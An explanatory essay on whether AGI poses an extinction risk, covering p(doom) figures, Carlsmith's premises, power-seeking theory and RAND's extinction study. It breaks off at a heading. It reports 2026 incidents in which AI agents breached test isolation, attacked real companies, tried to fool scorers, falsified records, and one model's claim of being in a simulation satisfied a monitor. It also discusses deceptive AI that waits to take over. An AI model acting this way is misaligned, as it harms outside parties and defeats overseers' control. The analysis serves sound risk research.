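# Is human extinction from AGI a serious risk or a scare story? The disagreement among researchers and the public

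## What is claimed, and what each side means by it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the mental work humans can. Some researchers believe that AGI, or the more powerful machines it might help build, could kill every human being. Others consider this a scare story, meaning a frightening scenario that spreads for reasons other than the evidence. Both camps include leading experts. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe, but LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

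### A short history

The mathematician I. J. Good, a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set out the core idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good was hopeful. He thought that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later argument is about that condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that a machine can be extremely capable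 and still have goals incompatible with human welfare, and that its makers may get only one chance to set those goals correctly.

For years, the people who discussed whether AI could cause human extinction were mostly academics, programmers and members of a few online forums. The wider public joined in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. The argument intensified again in September 2026, when new warnings came from inside the AI companies (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Associated Press). Within weeks, Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called the summer "totally frustrating" in an interview with Cerf (2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). Jordan does not mind people discussing far-fetched things from time to time, but he objects that this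 one had become the main way of talking about AI.

### The terms

There is no agreed test for AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give an example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put a 96% chance on "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the 96% figure but thought it meant little for policy.

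Researchers who run surveys need a stricter definition. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible rather than what employers would adopt.

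Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Most arguments that AI could cause human extinction are about superintelligence, with AGI as the stage before it. A person can therefore expect AGI within a few years and still think the danger is remote, because they doubt Good's argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from misuse, in which a human intends the harm. Misuse includes a terrorist designing a virus with an AI system's help, while misalignment includes a system built for research that starts working against its makers to protect a goal of its own. A single figure for "the risk from AI" may include either or both.

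Extinction means the death of every human being. This is a much stronger claim than disaster, since a calamity that killed 99% of the world's population would leave more than 80 million people alive. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control of their future for good. Existential risk covers extinction and any equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Grey and Segerie call a disaster catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows for eventual recovery. By these definitions, a war that killed two billion people might not be an existential catastrophe if humanity could recover. A future in which machines ruled forever would be one, even if nobody died early.

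P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among forum users and AI researchers, and people often give a number without saying what counts as doom or by when.

### How a figure changes its meaning

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 2% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050, and a further 6% chance that by then people have survived but lost control for good. If a survey asks her about "extinction or permanent disempowerment" by 2050, she answers 8%. If it asks the same question without a date, she answers 20%, because she thinks the danger continues after 2050. All three answers are consistent, but a careless reporter could describe any of them as the chance that AI destroys humanity.

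Such mistakes are common in published work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents a public list of experts' p(doom) figures as estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but its own footnote defines p(doom) as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes", a wider category. The people listed also answered different questions. Some gave a figure for the next decade, some for the next century, and at least one assumed that superintelligence is built. The paper gives Hinton's estimate as 50%, but he has offered two figures, above 50% on his own reasoning and 10 to 20% after allowing for what other people think.

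Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in all three main wordings of their survey question, never about extinction alone. But the heading above the results is "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", so anyone who reads only the heading will come away with a stronger claim than the respondents made.

Reports can just as easily leave out the time limit. In September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives the time limit, the next ten years, but the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* omits it. If a 10% risk recurred every decade, the chance of surviving a century would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, making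 the risk over the century about 65%. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century, by contrast, is only about 1% per decade.

The "average" of a group of answers can also mean either the median or the mean, which may be far apart. For example, ten invented replies to a question about extinction might be 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The median, or middle value, is 5%. The mean, the total divided by ten, is 16.3%, and the two highest answers account for nearly three quarters of it. If the last person's answer rises from 70% to 100%, the mean rises to 19.3% and the median stays at 5%. Real answers about AI are skewed in much the same way. On one wording of the question, Grace and colleagues got a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. An activist who says that researchers put the risk at 16% and a sceptic who says that the typical researcher puts it at 5% can both be quoting that survey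 correctly. The median describes the middle respondent, while the mean is the better guide for someone who has no idea which respondent to trust and wants to give each of them equal weight.

### "Serious risk" and "scare story"

People who call extinction a serious risk may mean that it is likely. They may mean that it is unlikely but so bad that it deserves great effort to prevent, just as airlines spend heavily to prevent accidents that almost never happen. Or they may mean only that nobody can yet rule it out. These claims need very different amounts of evidence, and a speaker's probability estimate does not show which one is meant. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. That is about a thousand times higher than any figure Narayanan and Kapoor would call techno-optimist.

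"Scare story" is at least as ambiguous. It can mean that the claim is false or that people exaggerate a real danger. It can also mean that the claim came from novels and films, or that some people profit from repeating it. These last two points may be true without settling how large the risk is. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, three decades before anyone built one. A drug company gains when people fear a disease, even if the disease is real. Evidence about origins and motives is a reason to discount someone's testimony, but it doesn't refute their argument.

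The sceptics explain the warnings differently. In the interview with Cerf, Jordan calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and accuses the AI companies of seeking attention. He suspects that "we're saving humanity" will become their excuse to shareholders for missed targets. LeCun calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and attributes them to "paranoia" among people in AI labs who follow effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI. Jordan's account implies that the warnings are partly calculated, while LeCun's implies that many of the people giving them are sincere but mistaken.

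Several of these readings are compatible. A person can believe that the chance of extinction is 1%, that a 1% chance of losing everyone justifies a good deal of research, and that most news coverage of the subject is sensational. She can therefore think, without contradiction, that the risk is serious and that there is also a scare story. Fewer of the readings conflict, but nobody can consistently say that extinction is likely and that the claim is false, or that it remains possible and that it is pure fantasy.

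### Four positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the probability of extinction above 95%. He and Nate Soares mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. Their claim is conditional on somebody building superintelligence with anything like present methods. They think governments could prevent that, so they campaign for a worldwide ban.

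The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that catastrophe is improbable but likely enough to act on. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within the next century at about one in ten, a figure that includes outcomes short of extinction. People who favor acting on low odds multiply the probability by the number of lives at stake, so a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that some people go further and count every life that could ever exist in the future. The loss then becomes so vast that even a minuscule probability outweighs everything else, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. This is a good objection to relying on minuscule probabilities, but it has much less force against 1% or 10%. Narayanan and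 Kapoor concede that even a 1% risk to billions of living people would have drastic implications for policy, but they dispute the basis for the 1% estimate.

LeCun considers the risk negligible. In 2024 he put it below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid wiping humanity out. In Seoul in October 2026 he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to *Yann LeCun: "AI domination of humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman system will appear overnight and take charge. His "zero concerns", quoted in the headline of Forlini's article, referred only to a recent run of incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. He blames those incidents on leaky test environments and poor oversight. Someone could accept that explanation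 and still worry about what a far more capable system would do in a leaky test environment.

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a probability of extinction from AI because they think no meaningful number exists. A forecaster can estimate a probability from past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no past cases of anything like extinction by AI. A forecaster can also work from a trusted theory. Astronomers estimate asteroid risk by combining the physics of an impact with records of thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates made without either basis "feelings dressed up as numbers". They still favour government measures that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom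 has to justify the estimate behind the limit.

Molly Hickman of Metaculus replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that numbers make forecasters accountable, since other people can check who keeps getting AI progress right. That works for questions that resolve within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasting AI milestones. It helps less with extinction, because no one would be left to check a forecast that came true. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but this is itself a judgement about how a probability would change, and it needs the same kind of support that they find missing from everyone else's estimates.

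## The argument that AGI could end humanity, step by step

Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI takeover by counting earlier ones, so the case for it rests on an argument about what very capable machines would do. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), broke that argument into six premises so that people could see where they disagreed with him. Carlsmith then worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He chose 2070 as his deadline because many of his readers could expect to live long enough to find out whether he was right. Each premise assumes that the ones before it are true:

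1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would do for those plans, and beat the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power.
2. People will have strong incentives to build such systems and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to use.
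4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control.
6. That loss of control will be an existential catastrophe.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the much stronger claim that nobody using present methods can choose what a superintelligence will want, that it will almost certainly want something incompatible with human survival, and that people would lose the resulting conflict. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a single all-powerful machine or a sudden leap in ability. He points out that chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no single human rules it. Many competing AI systems could leave people in the same position.

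### Goals, intelligence and power

Both versions rely on two ideas that Bostrom made standard. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. Carlsmith's example is a program that tries to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing, and it never switches to trying to win on the grounds that winning is the proper aim of chess. If the thesis is right, people cannot rely on a very intelligent machine to work out that killing is wrong and stop wanting to do it.

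Orthogonality removes one reason to feel safe, but it gives no reason to expect harm, because it claims only that intelligence and goals can vary independently in principle. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the observation that they might still go together in practice. A system that learns from an enormous amount of human writing might be far more likely to end up with recognisably human values than with the goal of making paperclips.

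That reason is supposed to come from instrumental convergence, the idea that the same few means help achieve many different goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists Bostrom's examples: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's joke that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot would have a reason to stop someone switching it off even if it didn't fear death or dislike people.

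Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised the idea mathematically in 2021. They defined the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of possible goals, and proved that, in many kinds of environment, the best strategy for a randomly chosen goal tends to lead towards high-power situations. Suppose, for example, that a machine can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose from nine others. If its goal is drawn at random, so that each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, staying on is the better choice for nine goals out of ten. The proof's assumptions are unrealistic, because developers do not draw goals at random and the systems they train do not follow perfect strategies.

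### Building the machines and putting them to work

Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that the technology would be feasible by 2070 and, if it was, an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build it. He used "incentive" in a modest sense. If people want tables and flammable ones are the cheapest to make, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every customer would prefer nonflammable ones. His main doubt about the incentives premise was whether the work would require agents, since collections of narrow tools might do it.

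That doubt looks much weaker in late 2026. AI agents now plan and carry out technical work for a day or more without human help. Anthropic found that individual runs in one set of cybersecurity tests involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a similar exercise in July, and many ran for several days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Hacking is on Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power, and agents in both sets of tests broke into real organisations. People can still argue about how many of the tasks on that list machines do better than the best humans, but the older objection that software cannot pursue a long plan in the real world no longer holds.

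Narayanan and Kapoor make a better objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), because it allows for AI becoming very capable. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting the world to use them. Adoption is slow. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to reorganise production around it. In fields where mistakes kill people, regulators and professional caution slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to spread over decades, which would give people time to find faults while the damage is still limited.

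This is a good reason to doubt that AI will suddenly be running hospitals and armies. It is less reassuring about systems still inside the companies developing them, because nobody has to adopt those first. All the break-ins described below happened during tests. Grey and Segerie also list races between developers as one factor that makes every other AI risk worse, since a company afraid of falling behind has a reason to cut its testing short.

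### Giving a machine safe aims

Programmers train a modern AI system by rewarding outputs that score well, adjusting billions of internal numbers and repeating the process. They do not write its aims into it line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such systems are grown, not crafted. They compare training with natural selection, which favoured humans who left more descendants but still produced a species that invented contraception. A process can select strongly for one result and still produce a creature that wants something else.

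David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews two ways small systems have already learned goals their developers didn't intend. Developers may reward the wrong thing. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Developers may also reward the right thing, and the system may still learn the wrong goal. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys for their own sake. Where there were plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

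Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts these examples but denies that they show much about superintelligence, because nearly every system will be misaligned to some degree. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but hardly a threat. The argument needs systems that care so little about human control, or so much about something else, that they would sweep people aside. Thorstad also thinks the standard stories assume a strangely ignorant machine. In one, by Russell, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which was not the best model available, and it refused because the purpose was to save lives.

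His test is evidence against scenarios in which a machine misunderstands an instruction. It is weaker evidence about how a machine will behave when it understands the instruction but the task rewards something else. AI systems, like people, can know the right answer and fail to act on it. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found justifications for fixing prices in a business simulation, although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical. Many of the agents in OpenAI's test acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company was not part of their task, and attacked it anyway.

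LeCun's technical objection is that engineers can choose a different design. He wants systems that use a model of the world to search for actions that satisfy explicit objectives, including guardrails that the system cannot remove. He thinks today's language models are hard to control and expects something better to replace them. In an online exchange with Russell in 2019, he said that only an extremely foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. In an essay that year, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from our evolutionary history and isn't part of intelligence, so engineers don't need to build it in.

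Russell's coffee robot is meant to answer the last point, because it resists being switched off without any urge to dominate. The guardrails are a more serious proposal, but a rule such as "Do not harm people" is very hard to define for situations nobody has foreseen, particularly when a system cleverer than its designers is looking for the best plan the rules allow. Also, the agents that caused trouble in 2026 were language models, so a safer design will lower the risk only if the leading companies switch to it before they build something dangerous.

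Carlsmith gave this premise a 40% probability, which is less pessimistic than his conclusion might suggest. He expected it to be very difficult to create a system that would not seek power in any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and developers can limit its abilities and monitor it. He also thought ordinary testing would expose many faulty systems before anyone wanted to use them. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, consider the argument nearly settled at this step.

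### How much power would it seek?

A machine with imperfect aims might still do nothing drastic. Thorstad's main criticism is that people move too quickly between three claims. Power may help agents with many different goals, but it does not follow that they will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

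Other philosophers have found different gaps. Dmitri Gallow argues that if an agent's desires are chosen at random, convergence makes some choices more likely without guaranteeing any of them. *The Veto Variable*, which defends a version of the thesis, concedes the related point that an incentive's strength can't be inferred from its direction. Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), concludes that there is some truth in the thesis but that it may predict little. It is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a seat on a company's board and a thousand extra computers are both forms of power, and which is greater depends on the agent's plan.

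Tarsney makes one important exception, for agents that have a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. The thesis predicts more about these agents because someone with total control can do almost anything, so we need to know less about their goals to see why they would want control. Convergence may therefore be a poor guide to today's agents and a better one to the superintelligent systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

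Thorstad's bank example also depends on his having other values that restrain him. Whether an AI system would have such values is again a question about training, so his reply should persuade only those who think developers can instil them. Thorstad also asks for proof that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power, while Carlsmith's premise requires only that some of the systems in use do serious damage. If thousands of companies run millions of agents, a small share of them could be enough to do that damage.

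Developers could try to train away a system's tendency to seek power by penalising it whenever they see it. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that seeking power often produces useful results, which developers reward. Penalising the visible cases could therefore favour systems that seek power discreetly, or when nobody is watching closely.

Given his earlier premises, Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance of a trillion dollars' worth of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He had doubts because smaller failures would probably come first and frighten people, the systems involved might be limited, and companies would want to avoid such large losses.

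### Would people fail to stop it?

Six hurricanes fall far short of the end of human control, and many doubters reject the argument at this step. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capability is different from power, and that people decide how much power to give AI. They would control AI with restricted access, independent monitoring, audits, and switches that cut a system off when it misbehaves, all of which engineers already use on other technology. They also doubt that a recklessly literal machine would be given important work, because one that misread its instructions badly enough to threaten humanity would have failed at much smaller jobs first.

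Carlsmith agrees with a good deal of this. A system seeking power would need computers, money, factories or human helpers to gain it. Some science requires slow laboratory experiments, however fast the scientist thinks. Defenders would have their own AI. People have also held back from technologies before. Countries such as the United States built fewer reactors after several nuclear accidents, and scientists have mostly avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. He put the chance of permanent loss of control at 40%, assuming that a trillion-dollar disaster had already happened.

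Carlsmith's figure is that high because he doubts whether people would learn from the early failures, which he calls warning shots. People may recognise a problem without solving it, and a hasty repair may hide it. For example, training that punishes a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting what their testers can see, so warnings could become rarer while the danger grows. Even when everyone knows about a fault, some companies or governments may carry on because they expect to gain. He compares this with climate change, which was still getting worse 125 years after a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

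Yudkowsky and Soares go further and expect a system that intended to take over to behave well until it was sure of winning, so its good behaviour beforehand would not prove it was safe. That is why they agree with Bostrom that the makers may get only one chance. This part of their case is the hardest to answer and to check, because a secretly hostile superintelligence would look the same as a perfectly safe one until it was too late. The smaller failures Narayanan and Kapoor describe would serve as a warning only if the system was careless rather than patient.

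### The break-ins of 2026

In 2021 Carlsmith wrote that it would be an early warning sign if AI agents lied to people, broke out of closed environments, got into systems without permission or tampered with how they were scored. Within about five years, companies had reported most of these behaviors.

OpenAI's cybersecurity test in July 2026 was supposed to keep every agent isolated, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR studied the incident with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and were looking for another way to pass. Most of those in the attack seem to have been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already found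 a way to cheat but expected the scorer to detect it. OpenAI had not switched on that check, and the cheat would have earned full marks.

METR used AI to sort the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack in its busiest period, though its staff had no time to check the sorting in detail. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, 66 in getting shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 in helping other agents. The 66 illustrate instrumental convergence fairly well on a small scale, since agents with many different tasks went after the same resources, which were useful for almost any task. The agents' behavior fit the prediction of self-preservation much less well. Some deliberately sacrificed their own chance of passing, or ended their own runs, so that the others could learn something. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, in a summary of the *Brief independent investigation*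 (2026), adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. They did falsify some records of their actions, but mainly with the scorer in mind.

In each of Anthropic's four cases, a Claude model was working alone. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was set up wrongly and it could reach real systems. Anthropic described the first three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and at that point thought they were closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. By September it had changed its mind, and it now blames recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, meaning that the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real.

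In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the target was real, it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unmistakable. An internal research model broke off its attack after it recognised that the environment was real, although in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to continue when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

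These incidents are most relevant to the premise that it is hard to give an AI safe aims. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, so training seems to have reduced the problem without removing it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's explanation that everything was simulated.

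These incidents provide much less evidence of a struggle for control of the world. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases, no coordination between agents and no attempt to escape oversight. Anthropic was judging its own products, and METR has begun an independent investigation, but the finding fits what METR saw at OpenAI, where the agents were trying to get a pass mark. A sceptic can fairly say that none of this resembles a plan to disempower humanity. Carlsmith's supporters can answer that the agents broke into a company without such a plan, by pursuing an ordinary task too persistently.

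The evidence is mixed on whether people can correct such behaviour. OpenAI had already caught agents misusing one of its internal systems in early July. It paused a number of tests, fixed the fault that had given the agents excessive access, wiped their messages and approved a restart on July 7. The next day, agents were again communicating without permission. But Hugging Face had locked the agents out by July 13, and Anthropic says that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, since the controls that failed were bad and better ones would have worked. One of METR's investigators was more worried, and Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

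METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Answering those two questions would do the most to change an estimate of the larger risk. The damage was far less than a trillion dollars, and no incident has yet tested whether people could contain a system more capable than themselves with its own long-term aims.

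### Multiplying the premises

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, so he could multiply them to get the probability that all the premises are true. The table compares his figures with those of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions, who reviewed his report for the forecasting company Good Judgment. Carlsmith published their figures in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The last two columns show invented figures for a worried person and a doubtful one.

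| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Worried | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 95% | 70% |
| Safe aims are much harder to achieve | 40% | 58% | 80% | 10% |
| Power-seeking does a trillion dollars' damage | 65% | 25% | 85% | 30% |
| Humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5% | 80% | 10% |
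| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% | 50% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.04% |

The worried person's result is about a thousand times the doubtful person's, although none of their individual estimates is absurd. Most of the gap comes from two premises, the difficulty of safe aims and the permanent loss of control. The worried person's figure is eight times higher on each, which gives a combined factor of 64. The other four premises together contribute a factor of about 16.

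The superforecasters were more inclined than Carlsmith to expect the technology, the incentives to use it and the difficulty of giving it the right aims. Multiplying the probabilities of those three premises gives 42% for them and 21% for him. But they thought the last three premises, about what would happen next, were much less likely, with a combined probability of 0.5% compared with his 25%. Part of that gap comes more from values than from forecasting, since the superforecasters gave only 40% to the claim that permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe. A person might reject that claim because they think machines would run things better than we do. Carlsmith thinks people may one day choose to share power with AI, but that having this forced on them by accident would very probably be a disaster.

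The table also shows that recent progress in AI settles little. If all three people now treated the technology and the incentives as certain and kept their other estimates the same, Carlsmith's 2021 estimate would rise from 5% to about 10%, and the worried person's from 44% to 52%. The doubtful person's would more than triple, but only to 0.15%. Someone who thinks that people will control these systems has little reason to panic when the systems improve, unless the improvement makes them harder to control.

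Carlsmith never put much weight on the exact result. His low and high guesses for the premises produced totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, tried the same exercise in the Alignment Newsletter and got 3%, later adjusted to about 4%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, but doubling the probability of just one, such as the difficulty of safe aims from 40% to 80%, would be enough to explain the rise. He announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining Anthropic in November 2025, and said he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person there.

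Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of the steps makes the risk look too small, partly because people find it hard to judge each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. Suppose someone thinks controlling AI is equally likely to be hard, in which case each of three bad steps has a 90% chance, or easy, in which case each has a 10% chance. If she estimates the steps separately, she gives each one 50%, and multiplying gives 12.5%. The right answer is 36.5%, because if the first step happens, control is probably hard and the other steps are likely to follow. People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%, so anyone who refuses to go above 90% can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by adding steps.

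The superforecasters' answers provide some evidence of this. Their separate figures multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked about the whole chain directly. Carlsmith tried to guard against the problem by rewriting his argument with three premises, and still got about 5%, though he admitted he was used to his original numbers by then. He also pointed out that the product is a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises is false. He would have added a percentage point or two for that.

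The estimate also depends on which outcome is broken into steps, because multiplying the steps' probabilities tends to make either doom or survival look improbable. Soares thinks that there are many separate routes to disaster and that survival requires a long run of good luck. The forecaster Eli Lifland similarly complains in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith asks how the world would reach a catastrophe, when he could have asked how it would reach a state in which catastrophe was very unlikely. If safety requires five things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of safety is only 33%.

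A single overall guess isn't necessarily better. In a forum discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to be true for it to hold. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that such numbers have neither past cases nor a tested theory behind them applies to every estimate in the table and to the direct guesses. The premises are more useful for finding where people disagree than for measuring the danger. Even if they are all true, extinction doesn't necessarily follow, because people could lose control permanently and still survive.

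## From loss of control to human extinction

People live on every continent, in cities and deserts and on remote islands. To kill them all, an AI would have to do far more than cause a disaster or take over governments. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that even after a process had devastated the world's institutions, killing the survivors would still require another step. Some survivors would depend much less on modern infrastructure than city dwellers do.

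Humanity's dispersal across the world is a strong but imperfect defence against extinction. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that some natural cataclysms of the distant past might wipe out humanity if they happened today.

### The RAND study

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three started out sceptical. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone,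 not whether it would want to, and they counted nothing short of total extinction. They looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change, which many people already regard as threats to human survival.

They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. There are too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Such a war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive.

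The team worried more about disease. A pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. An AI would also have to reach the communities that would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. The team could not tell whether extinction by disease was likely but could not rule it out, according to passages of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

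Their conclusion about climate change depended on the cause. If AI sped up ordinary warming, people could move to places that were still habitable, such as the poles. The report called deliberate heating with much more powerful greenhouse gases "a true extinction threat" that might disprove the hypothesis. But the researchers thought it was unclear what an AI would contribute to such a scheme.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

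- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people while hiding what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after its human maintainers had died

Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He accepts that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. But he opposes halting AI development because he thinks people would be giving up large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most dangerous greenhouse gases, watch for pandemics and fund AI safety research.

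The last item on the list is a real obstacle today, because power stations, chip factories and data centres need human workers. An AI that killed everyone now would soon stop working. Even a hostile AI would therefore have a reason to wait, but this may not protect people for long. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND researchers warn that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

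### The reply to RAND

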